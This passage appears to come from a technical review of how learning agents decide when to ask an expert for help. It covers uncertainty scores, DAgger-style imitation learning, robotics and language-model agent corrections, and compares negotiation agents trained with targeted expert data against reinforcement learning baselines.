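Suppose the partner's network gives "agree" a probability of 0.96 and each of four other acts 0.01. Reinforcement learning has moved the learner to one of those four acts, which it now chooses 80% of the time, with 5% for each of the remaining acts. The learner's own entropy is 0.78, which is fairly low. The average surprise of its acts under the partner's network is 4.38. Information theory splits that figure into two parts:

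average surprise = entropy of the learner's policy + gap between the two policies

The gap, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 3.60 here. It is zero when both policies give every act the same probability. This is the case at the start of training, because the learner and the partner are copies of each other. The most surprising acts at that point are rare draws from the policy they share. The gap appears as training changes the learner but not the partner.

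When a model scores its own acts, there is no gap, and its average surprise equals its average entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested both scores in this way on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for language-model agents. It measured how often a failed task had a higher uncertainty score than a successful one, with guessing expected to achieve 0.5. Across two models and two types of task, the results ranged from 0.47 to 0.65 for surprise and from 0.47 to 0.66 for entropy, and the two never differed by more than 0.02 in the same test. Both were therefore weak guides to whether an agent would fail. In the 2021 method, one policy chooses the acts and another scores them, so surprise carries information that entropy lacks.

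The partner's network can score the learner's acts because it was trained with supervised learning on both sides of every recorded conversation. To compute the score, Kwon and colleagues give it the learner's values, c_A, which the partner never sees during play. They have both agents' values because they run the simulation.

This makes the score different from the surprise of a partner who knows only the conversation. Suppose a player who values the ball asks for it with probability 0.6, and a player to whom it is worthless asks for it with probability 0.02. If a learner to whom the ball is worthless asks for it as a bluff, the act scores log 0.02 = −3.91 given the learner's values. A partner who considered both kinds of player equally likely would expect the request with probability 0.31, for a score of −1.17. The rule therefore flags a bluff that would look ordinary to the partner. The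 rule could not score the other side's acts in the same way if the other side were a person with undisclosed values. Oh and colleagues list uncertainty about messages from other parties as an open problem for language-model agents too, since the source of those messages has different probabilities from the agent's own.

According to the 2021 diagnosis, badgering results from the partner's poor replies, but the score measures these only indirectly. It measures how likely the partner's network would have been to make the learner's move in the learner's place. A partner can still reply well to a very surprising demand, for example with "disagree", or reply badly to an ordinary move. The entropy and margin rules also use the learner's values, so they measure uncertainty about the learner's next act. To measure uncertainty about the reply, the network would need the partner's values and the conversation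 up to and including the learner's move.

### Ignorance and legitimate variety

In turn B, the network gave each of the five acts a probability of 0.2. Its training data may have contained almost nothing like that situation, in which case more examples would help. Or the data may have contained a hundred people in the same position, twenty of whom chose each act. More examples would then only confirm that people differ, and an expert's answer would add one more reasonable choice to those already recorded.

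Statisticians call uncertainty from ignorance "epistemic" and uncertainty from variety or chance "aleatoric". *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) argues that active learning should ask about cases where uncertainty is epistemic rather than wherever it is high, and reports promising experimental results. Lin and colleagues explain that treating one trained model as the only possible model hides this distinction, because all of its uncertainty then looks aleatoric, even when the cause is ignorance.

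Several networks can help separate the two. Suppose researchers train five networks on different random samples of the same data and average their predictions. The standard formula is:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If all five networks give every act a probability of 0.2, the average prediction is also 0.2 for each act. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual networks are both 1.61, so the disagreement is 0. Now suppose each network gives 0.96 to a different act and 0.01 to each of the others. The average prediction is still 0.2 for each act, with an entropy of 1.61, but the individual networks each have an entropy of only 0.22, so the disagreement is 1.39. Each network makes a confident prediction based on its sample, but the predictions conflict, which suggests that the data do not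 determine which act to predict. A rule based only on the entropy of the average prediction would give both cases the same score.

This formula, known as BALD, can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. In the settings they examined, plain entropy tended to estimate that quantity better, yet BALD selected more useful training data. They suggest this is because BALD better tracks how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next few examples. In active learning, that matters more than what would happen after infinitely many examples.

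Disagreement between networks is also a more reliable sign of ignorance than agreement is of knowledge. Lin and colleagues note that agents with a shared training history can agree because they make the same mistakes. Five networks trained on samples of the low-diversity dataset would all have seen many examples of agreeing and few of refusing. Given a fourth demand for the whole pile, they might all predict "agree", even though none had seen such a demand.

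Bargaining adds a kind of uncertainty that is neither clearly epistemic nor clearly aleatoric. A player may not know what the ball is worth to the other side, and more recorded games would not reveal it, but the reply to another offer might. *Position* (2025) argues that the division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does not suit language-model agents that interact with users, and that researchers should study how agents detect, handle and communicate uncertainty during the interaction. Giving the network the learner's private values removes uncertainty about those values from the 2021 score. The score still mixes variety in how people with the same values bargain with gaps in what the network has learned, and the likelihood rule cannot distinguish the two.

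### When a robot should ask for help

The same problem arises in robotics. A robot that copies recorded demonstrations drifts into positions they did not cover, and a person's time is too valuable to spend on every such position.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let a robot hand control to a person for either of two reasons. One is novelty, which they measure by training several policies on random samples of the demonstrations and calculating how much their proposed movements vary. The other is risk:

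risk = 1 − estimated chance of completing the task

A second network supplies the estimate, which gives less weight to success further in the future. Risk covers situations that are familiar but leave little room for error. In the simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every demonstration included the moment when the ring reached the peg, so that moment was not novel, but a small mistake there could leave the ring stuck.

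The person chooses a budget, such as asking for help in 1% of time steps, and the method sets each of the two thresholds so that 1% of the states visited so far would exceed it. Hoque and colleagues use the risk estimate only in familiar states, because in unfamiliar states the network that produces it is no more trustworthy than the robot's policy.

After training, the robot completed the task without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Versions that used only risk or only novelty each succeeded in 49, and a version where a person watched continuously and decided when to step in succeeded in 57. The comparison was not entirely even, because in successful training episodes the full method received an average of 43.6 human actions, compared with 35.1 for the risk-only version and 7.8 for the novelty-only version. The number of interventions was similar, so the full method mainly got longer ones. Some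 of its advantage over novelty alone may come from the extra teaching.

For a negotiator, the equivalent of risk would be the estimated chance of ending without a good deal, but the 2021 score includes no similar measure.

Variation between policies has another weakness. If there are two good ways around an obstacle, some policies may go left and others right, even when the data cover both routes well. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, therefore ignore the proposed actions and look only at the situation. Their method, CRSAIL, measures the distance from the robot's current state to the fifth-nearest state for which the expert has already supplied an action. A large distance means the expert has given little guidance nearby.

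CRSAIL sets its threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses the ranking of past scores to decide what counts as unusual. The initial policy first runs without help, and the method calculates the distance for every state it visits. With N such states and a setting called α, the threshold is the distance at this position in the list, counting from the smallest:

m = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

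The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 states and α = 0.93, the value for two of the three tasks, the threshold is the 70th-smallest distance. About 93% of the states in that first run would therefore have triggered a question. The learner asks less often later because the threshold stays fixed while the expert's answers add known states, leaving fewer states far from a known one. Firouzkouhi and colleagues advise against recalculating the threshold during training, because that would keep the rate of questions roughly constant.

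CRSAIL was tested on three simulated tasks, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning as the expert. The table shows the number of expert queries CRSAIL used as a share of the number used by each of two alternatives: DAgger, which queries the expert about every state, and the earlier method that used the fewest queries on each task.

| Task | Compared with DAgger | Compared with the best earlier method |
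|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 34.7% |
| Pushing a cylinder to a target | 28.3% | 52.2% |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | 132.9% |

CRSAIL thus asked up to about 96% fewer questions than DAgger and up to 65% fewer than the earlier methods. On the hopping task, it asked a third more questions than ThriftyDAgger, but it reached the expert's level in 24 of 25 runs, compared with 22 for ThriftyDAgger. The hopping expert often fell over, and Firouzkouhi and colleagues think this made the novelty of a state less informative, because the expert's data mixed successful and failing movements.

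Conformal prediction usually comes with a guarantee about how many new cases will fall below the threshold, but only if they come from the same source as the old ones. A robot's states depend on one another, and its policy changes as it trains, so Firouzkouhi and colleagues describe the guarantee as an idealized reference. In practice, adjusting α makes the robot ask more or less often.

Applying this method to bargaining would require a measure of distance between negotiations, which is harder to define than the distance between positions of a robot arm. Changing one private value by a few points can turn a sensible offer into a wasteful one, while reordering the same offers may change nothing. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task.

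### Moves that mislead the scores

A rare move can be harmless. The parser uses "insist" only for repeated offers, so the network was trained on practically no examples of insisting on a new division. If the learner labels an ordinary counter-offer "insist", the partner's network should give the act a very low probability, which moves the game up the ranking, though the same division labelled "propose" might not. The expert then spends time on a game in which only the label was odd. Entropy and margin avoid this mistake at that turn because they do not depend on which act the learner chose.

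Common mistakes cause the opposite problem, because these rules can miss them. Nearly a quarter of the deals between people in the original data were wasteful, so a network trained on that data learns to predict such deals. Suppose the learner accepts 6-5 in the example game when 7-6 was available, and the network gives "agree" a probability of 0.9 and four other acts 0.025 each. The log-likelihood is −0.11, the entropy 0.46 and the margin 0.88, none of which is unusual. Several networks would probably make similar predictions, and the situation would be close to many recorded ones. Unless the learner does something unusual elsewhere in the game, none of these rules would select it for the expert.

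A rule based on outcomes could catch this mistake. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) starts from a robot's failed attempts, finds the step at which its policy first became unreliable, and groups the failures by type before asking for a demonstration. But this approach depends on how failure is defined. If any deal counts as a success, a 6-5 agreement would pass this test, as it would pass ThriftyDAgger's test for risk. The designer would have to count a wasteful deal as a failure, which is possible in simulation, where both players' values are available.

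A familiar move in an unfamiliar context is harder to judge. The likelihood rule accounts for context because it bases the probability of a move on the conversation and the learner's values. If people in the data rarely accepted a deal worth nothing to them, the network can learn to give "agree" a low probability after such an offer, so the act will stand out. This works only if the data contain enough such offers. After a fourth demand for the whole pile, the network may still give "agree" a probability of 0.7, and if the learner then agrees, the act scores only −0.36. The situation never appeared in the training data, but the high probability makes the move look routine. A distance that included the whole conversation would have a better chance of flagging this game, because four identical demands in a row are unusual whatever the learner does next.

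## How an expert's answer is obtained and changes the policy

The expert takes over the partner's side of each selected game and plays it to the end, rather than grading or commenting on it. In the main version of the 2021 method, only the partner trains on the completed games. These games affect the learner later, through changes in the partner's replies.

### One round of training

Kwon and colleagues train the two agents in rounds. One round goes as follows:

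1. The learner plays 4,086 practice negotiations against the partner, and reinforcement learning adjusts the learner as it plays.
2. The partner's network gives each negotiation a novelty score, which depends on the learner's least expected act.
3. The 500 most novel negotiations, about 12% of the total, go to the expert.
4. The expert receives the partner's private values and the conversation up to the flagged turn, then bargains with the learner until the negotiation ends.
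5. The 500 completed negotiations join the partner's training data.
6. The partner trains on the enlarged data with supervised learning.
7. The learner resumes reinforcement learning against the retrained partner.

The expert knows no more than the partner did, since the learner's values stay hidden. The learner also keeps making its own moves, so the expert has to respond to whatever it tries next. The expert therefore answers by playing live from the flagged turn onward, and the length of the answer depends on when that turn comes. The expert makes every reply in the game if the learner's opening demand is surprising, but if the first surprise is the fourth demand, the partner has already made three replies.

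The expert plays a smaller share of the games as training goes on, because the learner's demands stop being surprising as the partner's network trains on more of them. Kwon and colleagues found that the retrained partner at first made Pareto-optimal deals more often than a partner that had never been updated, but this lead lasted only until about the fourth epoch, or pass of training. They link the later decline to the smaller amount of expert play in the new data.

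### A repeated demand that stops paying

Suppose that in a practice game with the same 1 book, 3 hats and 1 ball, the learner demands everything, receives a counter-offer, and demands everything again. The partner's network gives the repetition a very low probability, so the game is among the 500 and the expert takes over. Because agreeing would leave the expert with nothing, it asks for the book and two hats, and asks again each time the learner repeats its demand. The deadlocked game described earlier shows this behavior, because the partner in that test was the same policy that served as the expert.

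One refusal from the expert changes the policy only a little, because the old agreements stay in the data and it takes many refusals to outweigh them. Suppose the partner's data contain 20 positions like this one, and people agreed in 6 of them. A network that fits the data well then agrees with a probability of 30%. If the expert's games add 30 similar positions with only one agreement, the agreement rate in the data falls to 7 in 50, or 14%. A second round with the same result lowers it to 8 in 80, or 10%.

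Suppose a learner makes the demand up to five times before the game fails. If the partner accepts each demand with a probability of 30%, the learner averages 8.3 points. The average falls to 5.3 points at 14% and 4.1 points at 10%. Settling for 7-6 always earns 7 points, which is better than repeating the demand when the probability of acceptance is below about 21%.

The learner has not trained on any of the expert's games, but the change affects its rewards. If its running average is 8.3 points, the last act gets a reward of 1.7 when the demand succeeds and −8.3 when the game fails. At a 14% chance of acceptance, 47% of these games fail, so on balance the updates make the demand less likely.

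The same process can encourage a good move. Suppose the learner offers to give up all three hats at once, which would produce a 7-6 deal, but the partner rejects the offer because few people in its data made a similar one. If an expert accepts the offer, the partner learns to accept it too, and the learner then has a reason to keep making it.

### The simulated expert and the cost of a human one

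The expert in these experiments was a model that Kwon and colleagues trained with supervised learning on the full dataset of human negotiations. The learner and partner started from the low-diversity dataset. People took part only in the evaluation, in which 101 participants bargained with the finished agents.

Kwon and colleagues say that they use the full dataset only to create a stand-in for a human expert, and that a developer may have no such data in practice. A developer who did have it could simply train the partner on it. The experiment therefore tests whether the loop can pass on a better-informed negotiator's knowledge, but not whether people would supply that knowledge reliably.

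Unlike a person, the stand-in answers consistently, never gets bored, and already uses the five dialogue acts. It also inherits the habits of the crowd-workers in its data. It settled for 2 points in the game that ended 9-2, and in the evaluation it scored fewer points on average than the people it faced. A human expert might have refused more often, and the partner would then have learned to be tougher.

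Kwon and colleagues would ideally get the answers from a person, or from a committee of people with diverse backgrounds. They think these people only need to know how to communicate with their own interests in mind, and don't have to be diplomats or lawyers.

Kwon and colleagues estimate that an answer takes less than a minute on average. If 50 people working at once each gave 10 answers, a batch of 500 would take about 10 minutes, or at most 8.3 hours of work in total. At the $9.50 an hour that Kwon and colleagues paid participants in the evaluation, the batch would cost about $79. Their graphs cover five epochs of training, so if each epoch needed a fresh batch, the total would be about $400, plus pay for the time spent on instructions and practice.

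The estimate looks plausible for this small game, since participants in the evaluation finished several negotiations, a quiz and the surveys in 6 to 10 minutes. A negotiation over a contract would take much longer. Even in the small game, the incentives could be a bigger problem than the price. An expert paid per answer could save time by agreeing quickly, like the crowd-workers behind the original data, and the expert is supposed to correct that habit.

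### Teaching the learner as well as the partner

The expert influences the learner only through the partner, so it is hard to explain exactly how a given answer changes the learner. Kwon and colleagues therefore also tried training both agents directly on the expert's games.

The direct route gave the learner a lower point lead and a higher share of Pareto-optimal deals than the indirect route. Kwon and colleagues think the learner became more compromising because the expert's games contain more examples of efficient bargaining. Another reason may be that the learner usually scored lower in these games, so copying them often meant copying the weaker side. In those the expert completed during the first epoch, the learner finished 2.24 points behind on average.

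Both routes gave a higher point lead than interleaved training and more Pareto-optimal deals than plain reinforcement learning. Kwon and colleagues consider the two routes equally valid. The choice depends on whether the designer wants the expert's games to show the learner how to behave (the direct route) or to change which behaviour earns reward and let the learner work out its own response (the indirect route).

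### Why small copying errors add up

The idea of asking an expert about the situations a policy reaches comes from research on imitation learning. A policy trained on recordings of an expert can make moves that lead to situations the recordings don't cover. Researchers call this gap between training and use covariate shift. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that it can make the loss from copying errors grow with the square of the task's length.

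Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy makes an error with probability ε in the situations an expert would reach. If each error affected only its own step, the policy would make about Tε errors. But an error can take the policy into an unfamiliar situation, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. An error at step t then spoils up to T − t + 1 steps. Adding these losses over all the steps, each weighted by ε, gives about T²ε/2. The formal bound is a little looser:

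J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a policy over the task, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. The copying policy is π, and the expert's policy is π*.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which errors do grow this way. A policy predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives only its own last prediction. One error therefore makes the next predictions wrong until another error cancels it. With an error rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives an average of 0.5 wrong predictions in 10 steps and 29 in 100 steps, which is more than fifty times as many errors in a sequence ten times as long.

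More recordings of the same kind do not solve the problem. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a person's laps. The kart kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the policy trained on, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a policy copied a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner had never been in that position. The partner that faces a fourth demand for the whole pile has the same difficulty.

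### DAgger: asking about the policy's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, the baseline in the CRSAIL tests, whose name is short for Dataset Aggregation. In round i, the policy that plays is a mixture:

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i

Here π̂_i is the current learned policy, and β_i is the probability that the expert chooses the move instead. The expert also gives the action they would take in every situation the game reaches, regardless of who makes the move. The designer adds these pairs of situations and actions to the data from earlier rounds and trains the next policy on all of it. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

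In the simplest version, the expert makes all the moves in the first round. After that, the learned policy plays by itself and makes its own mistakes, while the expert supplies the correct actions. With one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Mario also learned to get unstuck, because the policy kept reaching obstacles and the planner kept supplying the actions to get past them.

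DAgger's guarantee grows in proportion to the length of the task:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

The term ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected over N rounds, and u is the most that departing once from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T. For a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1% and u = 1, the middle term is 1. The corresponding term for plain copying is 100, large enough that the bound would hold even if the policy failed at every step.

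The guarantee holds only if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task even when the expert takes over, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. Bargaining includes both recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes. A player can follow a clumsy counter-offer with a better one, but agreeing to a bad deal and confirming it ends the game, so the player can't win back the lost points.

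The learning algorithm must also be "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues show that DAgger has this property when the training loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss generally lacks this shape, so for negotiation networks the bound is only a guide. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited games in each round. The bound is useful only if some available policy can copy the expert well in all the collected situations, because otherwise ε_N stays high.

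Kwon and colleagues describe their use of an expert as in the spirit of DAgger, but they ask the expert about 500 negotiations instead of every situation, and the expert continues each negotiation instead of naming one act at a time. On the indirect route, the partner receives the correction, while the learner it faces keeps changing. DAgger's guarantee assumes fixed rules for what follows each action, so it does not apply here.

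### Language models that hand over mid-task

Language-model agents that work through long tasks also drift away from the examples they learned from. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in programming in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. They gave ten software problems to an expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to two student models that had learned to copy it. They used another model to convert the full history at each turn into a list of numbers, then measured how far the students' histories were from the expert's. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept growing.

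Their remedy closely resembles the 2021 takeover. A student model starts a task, and a stronger model, the expert, takes over at a random turn within the first 30 and finishes it. The expert isn't told that another model took the earlier steps. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then found the bug, fixed it and tested the fix. The student trains on the result, so this corresponds to the direct route.

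Lauffer and colleagues compared training on these corrections with training on complete expert runs. They also trained students on the students' own successful runs, a method the researchers consider comparable to reinforcement learning. They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The table shows results for the larger student, which has 32 billion parameters and learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

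| Additional training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| none | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |

The mixture with 961 runs of each kind did better than 3,000 complete expert runs, with about a third fewer examples. Training on the student's own successful runs made this model much worse. A student with 7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from training on its own runs, while training on corrections gave it a 14% relative improvement over training on complete expert runs.

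The larger student benefited only when it trained on just the expert's part of each run. When it also trained to reproduce its own earlier steps, it lost almost all of the gain and solved 31.8% of the problems. The 2021 method may have the same weakness because it adds whole negotiations to the data. A partner's network that learns to predict the learner's unreasonable demands may also become more likely to make them. The smaller student showed no such loss, so the risk for a negotiator is uncertain.

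Lauffer and colleagues also discarded every run that failed the software tests. An equivalent filter in bargaining, keeping only the games that end in a deal, would remove many of the refusals the partner needs to learn. An expert's answer can be good even when the expert turns down an unfair demand until the game fails.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher model, chosen at random, acted, and the teacher supplied its preferred action either way. In a second version, the student acted for a random number of turns and the teacher then finished the task. The students were versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in programming.

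They compared both versions with three common training methods. The first trained the student to copy the teacher's successful runs. The second was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which rewarded repairs that passed the software tests. In the third, on-policy distillation, the student acted alone and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. The scores below are the shares of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems solved.

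| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| copying successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| on-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| teacher finishes the task | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| teacher and student mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because that method used only 293 training problems, while the others used 2,338. The lead over on-policy distillation is a better test of the idea. That lead is 3.9 percentage points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger one, or about 18 and 17 more problems solved.

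Li and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from reducing covariate shift. They let the smaller student work alone and measured how far its word probabilities differed from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With pure copying, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training but later rose to 0.126. With either kind of mixing, it stayed near 0.10. This fits the DAgger explanation, although in the turn-by-turn version the teacher's share of the turns during training started at 100% and never fell below 60%, so training included fewer of the student's own mistakes than it would have in the simplest version of DAgger. In the other version, the student could act alone for up to 40 turns before the teacher took over.

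### How long the expert needs to stay

In the 2021 method, the expert plays every selected game to the end. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests whether a shorter takeover would be enough. A student model first learned from complete demonstrations by a stronger teacher. The student then attempted tasks, and the teacher took over at a random turn for a limited number of turns. The researchers then retrained the student on both the original demonstrations and the new continuations.

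The experiments used three kinds of task: answering questions by searching Wikipedia (HotpotQA), finding and moving objects in a household described in text (ALFWorld), and solving problems on a computer's command line (OpenThoughts-TB-Dev). Cost was measured by the price of the teacher's calls or, for the household tasks, the amount of text the teacher produced. The table compares the best result from complete demonstrations alone with the result from the shortest takeover that gave a clear gain over the initial student.

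| Task | Teacher's turns per takeover | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | 2 | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20.4% |
| command line | 3 | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 82.7% |
| household | until the end | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 4.9% |

Short takeovers were often nearly as good as complete ones. On the Wikipedia questions, stopping after two turns lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points compared with a complete takeover and saved 14.3% of the teacher's cost. On the command line, stopping after three turns saved 21.6% and scored 0.59 points lower, but the interval for that difference runs from −6.16 to 4.97, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or gain. The household tasks needed longer takeovers. Stopping after three turns scored 3.82 points below a complete takeover, while stopping after five reduced the gap to 1.77 points and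 saved 22.0%.

A single turn from the teacher was usually not enough. On the command line, three turns scored 7.76 points higher than one and cost only 11.0% more. One turn may not show the student how to get out of trouble. The teacher also has to process the whole history before it can act, and staying for a few more turns spreads that initial work over more actions. A human expert would likewise have to read the conversation before replying.

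Choosing when the teacher should intervene saved more. In one version, the teacher took over only in attempts that the student had failed, and the researchers kept only the continuations that succeeded. This reduced the teacher's cost by 30.4% for the Wikipedia questions and 41.5% for the household tasks. Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell by 0.48 points when the student trained on the full continuations, but most of that loss disappeared when it trained on only their first three turns. The later turns may have come from cases where the teacher was struggling too.

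The researchers also compared takeovers with reinforcement learning from the same starting student. On a set of 3,000 Wikipedia questions, one-turn takeovers reached 50.4% accuracy using the equivalent of 0.37 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. Two reinforcement learning algorithms needed 1.67 and 2.09 hours to pass that score. This comparison is fairer than the one by Li and colleagues because it counts the resources both methods used, including the teacher's calls.

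All three studies of language-model agents used stronger models as experts, and most of their tasks involved programming or the command line. Some earlier work on DAgger used human supervisors, mainly in driving and robotics. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant, the person decides when to take over. None of this work shows how many turns a person would need to correct a negotiator.

In Deal or No Deal, shorter takeovers would probably save the expert little work in ordinary games. Human conversations averaged 6.6 turns, so an expert who enters halfway through has only one or two replies left to make. The saving would come from long games in which the learner repeats its demand, because the partner learns less from a third or fourth refusal than from the first. But stopping early would leave the game without a final division, which the partner's network is also trained to predict. The designer would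 have to omit that part of the loss for unfinished games or ask the expert to finish some of them.

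## How targeted data compared with reinforcement learning in tests

Kwon and colleagues compared targeted data acquisition with three ways of training a negotiator without an expert: supervised learning, plain reinforcement learning and interleaved training. They report in the abstract "higher-reward and more Pareto-optimal solutions" than standard methods achieve, but the detailed results are more mixed. In simulation, the targeted agent had a larger point lead than the supervised and interleaved agents, but a smaller one than the plain reinforcement learner. It made Pareto-optimal deals more often than the plain reinforcement learner, but less often than the other two.

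### A deliberately poor starting point

The researchers built the low-diversity dataset to show how each method performs on bad data. They included only conversations in which fewer than half of the acts were distinct. A conversation with one proposal and four "agree"s would qualify, because only two of its five acts are distinct. The filter probably explains why this dataset contains so many agreements, because a second "agree" is always a repetition, while a second proposal counts as new if it divides the items differently.

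All four agents started from this dataset. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times with different random seeds, so the runs differed only in chance events, such as which acts an agent drew. In the tests, every agent negotiated with the simulated expert.

Three of the four measures were the point lead, the share of deals that were Pareto-optimal and the agreement rate. The fourth was novelty:

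novelty = 1 − average probability that the partner's network gives to the learner's acts

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to a learner's three acts, the average is 0.6 and the novelty is 0.4. Kwon and colleagues included this measure because they expected new moves to help with both self-interest and compromise. But high novelty doesn't prove skill. In a game with 35 possible moves, a learner that picked moves completely at random would average a probability of 1/35, whatever the network predicted, and its novelty would be 0.97.

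### Results against the simulated expert

The main results appear as curves over five epochs of training, without exact values. The table gives the order in which the agents finished.

| Training method | Point lead | Pareto-optimal share of deals | Agreement rate | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain reinforcement learning | highest | lowest | lowest | rises during training |
| targeted data acquisition | high | above plain reinforcement learning, below the other two | above plain reinforcement learning | highest |
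| interleaved training | low | high | high | stays closest to the starting policy |
| supervised learning | low | high | high | that of the starting policy |

The supervised agent was passive, the plain reinforcement learner badgered its partner, and the interleaved agent compromised too readily. The targeted agent had a smaller lead than the reinforcement learner, but it reached more agreements and its deals were more efficient.

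Kwon and colleagues also counted two rarer outcomes: deals with the highest possible joint score and deals in which both sides scored the same. In the example game with 1 book, 3 hats and 1 ball, the highest joint score is 13, split either 7-6 or 4-9, and no division gives both sides the same score.

| Training method | Highest joint score | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| supervised learning | 7% | 8% |
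| interleaved training | 6% | 7% |
| targeted data acquisition | 4% | 5% |
| plain reinforcement learning | 3% | 4% |

On both measures, the targeted agent was one percentage point above the plain reinforcement learner and three below the supervised agent. The error margins are 0.2 to 0.3 points, but the percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so the one-point gap could be anything from almost zero to two points. Failed negotiations, which end 0-0, evidently do not count as equal, because the plain reinforcement learner failed most often and still had the smallest share of equal outcomes. Kwon and colleagues present these figures as consistent with the Pareto results, and they are, but the agent with the simplest training and the worst data did best at sharing.

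Plain reinforcement learning can also make deals more efficient. When Lewis and colleagues applied it to an agent that had learned from the full dataset, the Pareto-optimal share of its deals with a simulated partner rose from 49.6% to 58.6%. Their agent wrote sentences and received some supervised updates, so the experiments differ in several ways. Still, the result suggests that poor starting data may partly explain why the 2021 reinforcement learner made inefficient deals.

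### Efficiency that leaves out the failures

The practice of leaving failed negotiations out of the Pareto-optimal share comes from Lewis and colleagues. Their results with human partners show how much this exclusion can matter. Multiplying the share by the agreement rate gives the percentage of all negotiations that ended in an efficient deal.

| Agent in 2017, against people | Pareto-optimal share of deals | Agreement rate | Efficient deals among all negotiations |
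|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | 66.2% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| imitation with planning | 78.3% | 72.1% | 56.5% |
| reinforcement learning with planning | 82.4% | 57.2% | 47.1% |

Over all negotiations, the agent with both reinforcement learning and planning reached an efficient deal less often than the agent that only imitated people. It looks the most efficient if we count only the negotiations that ended in a deal.

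In the 2021 simulation, the plain reinforcement learning agent had both the lowest agreement rate and the lowest Pareto-optimal share, so counting its failures to reach agreement would put it further behind the targeted agent.

### Negotiations with 101 people

Kwon and colleagues then recruited 101 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each person negotiated with the targeted agent, the three comparison agents and the expert, in random order. This within-subjects design makes the comparison fairer because a stubborn or easygoing participant affects every agent's results. The piles and values came from 390 test cases. The agents came from three training runs per method, compared with 20 in the simulation.

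The results broadly matched the simulation. The targeted agent had a higher point lead than the interleaved agent and made Pareto-optimal deals more often than the plain reinforcement learner. It also had the highest measured novelty. The plain reinforcement learner again had a higher point lead than the targeted and interleaved agents but closed fewer deals. With about 101 negotiations per agent, only fairly large differences in agreement rate are reliable. For example, an agreement rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

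The agents' average point leads were all negative, so people outscored them. This changes how failures affect the measure. Both sides score zero when a negotiation fails, so:

average point lead = agreement rate × average point lead in completed deals

Suppose an agent finishes 2 points behind in every deal it makes. If it closes 90% of its negotiations, its average lead is −1.8. If it closes only 50%, its lead improves to −1.0, although the person it represents has gained nothing. Kwon and colleagues correctly write that the reinforcement learner's aggression lowered its agreement rate, but the failed negotiations also made its point lead look better. If the targeted agent closed fewer deals than the interleaved one, its lead also looked somewhat better for the same reason.

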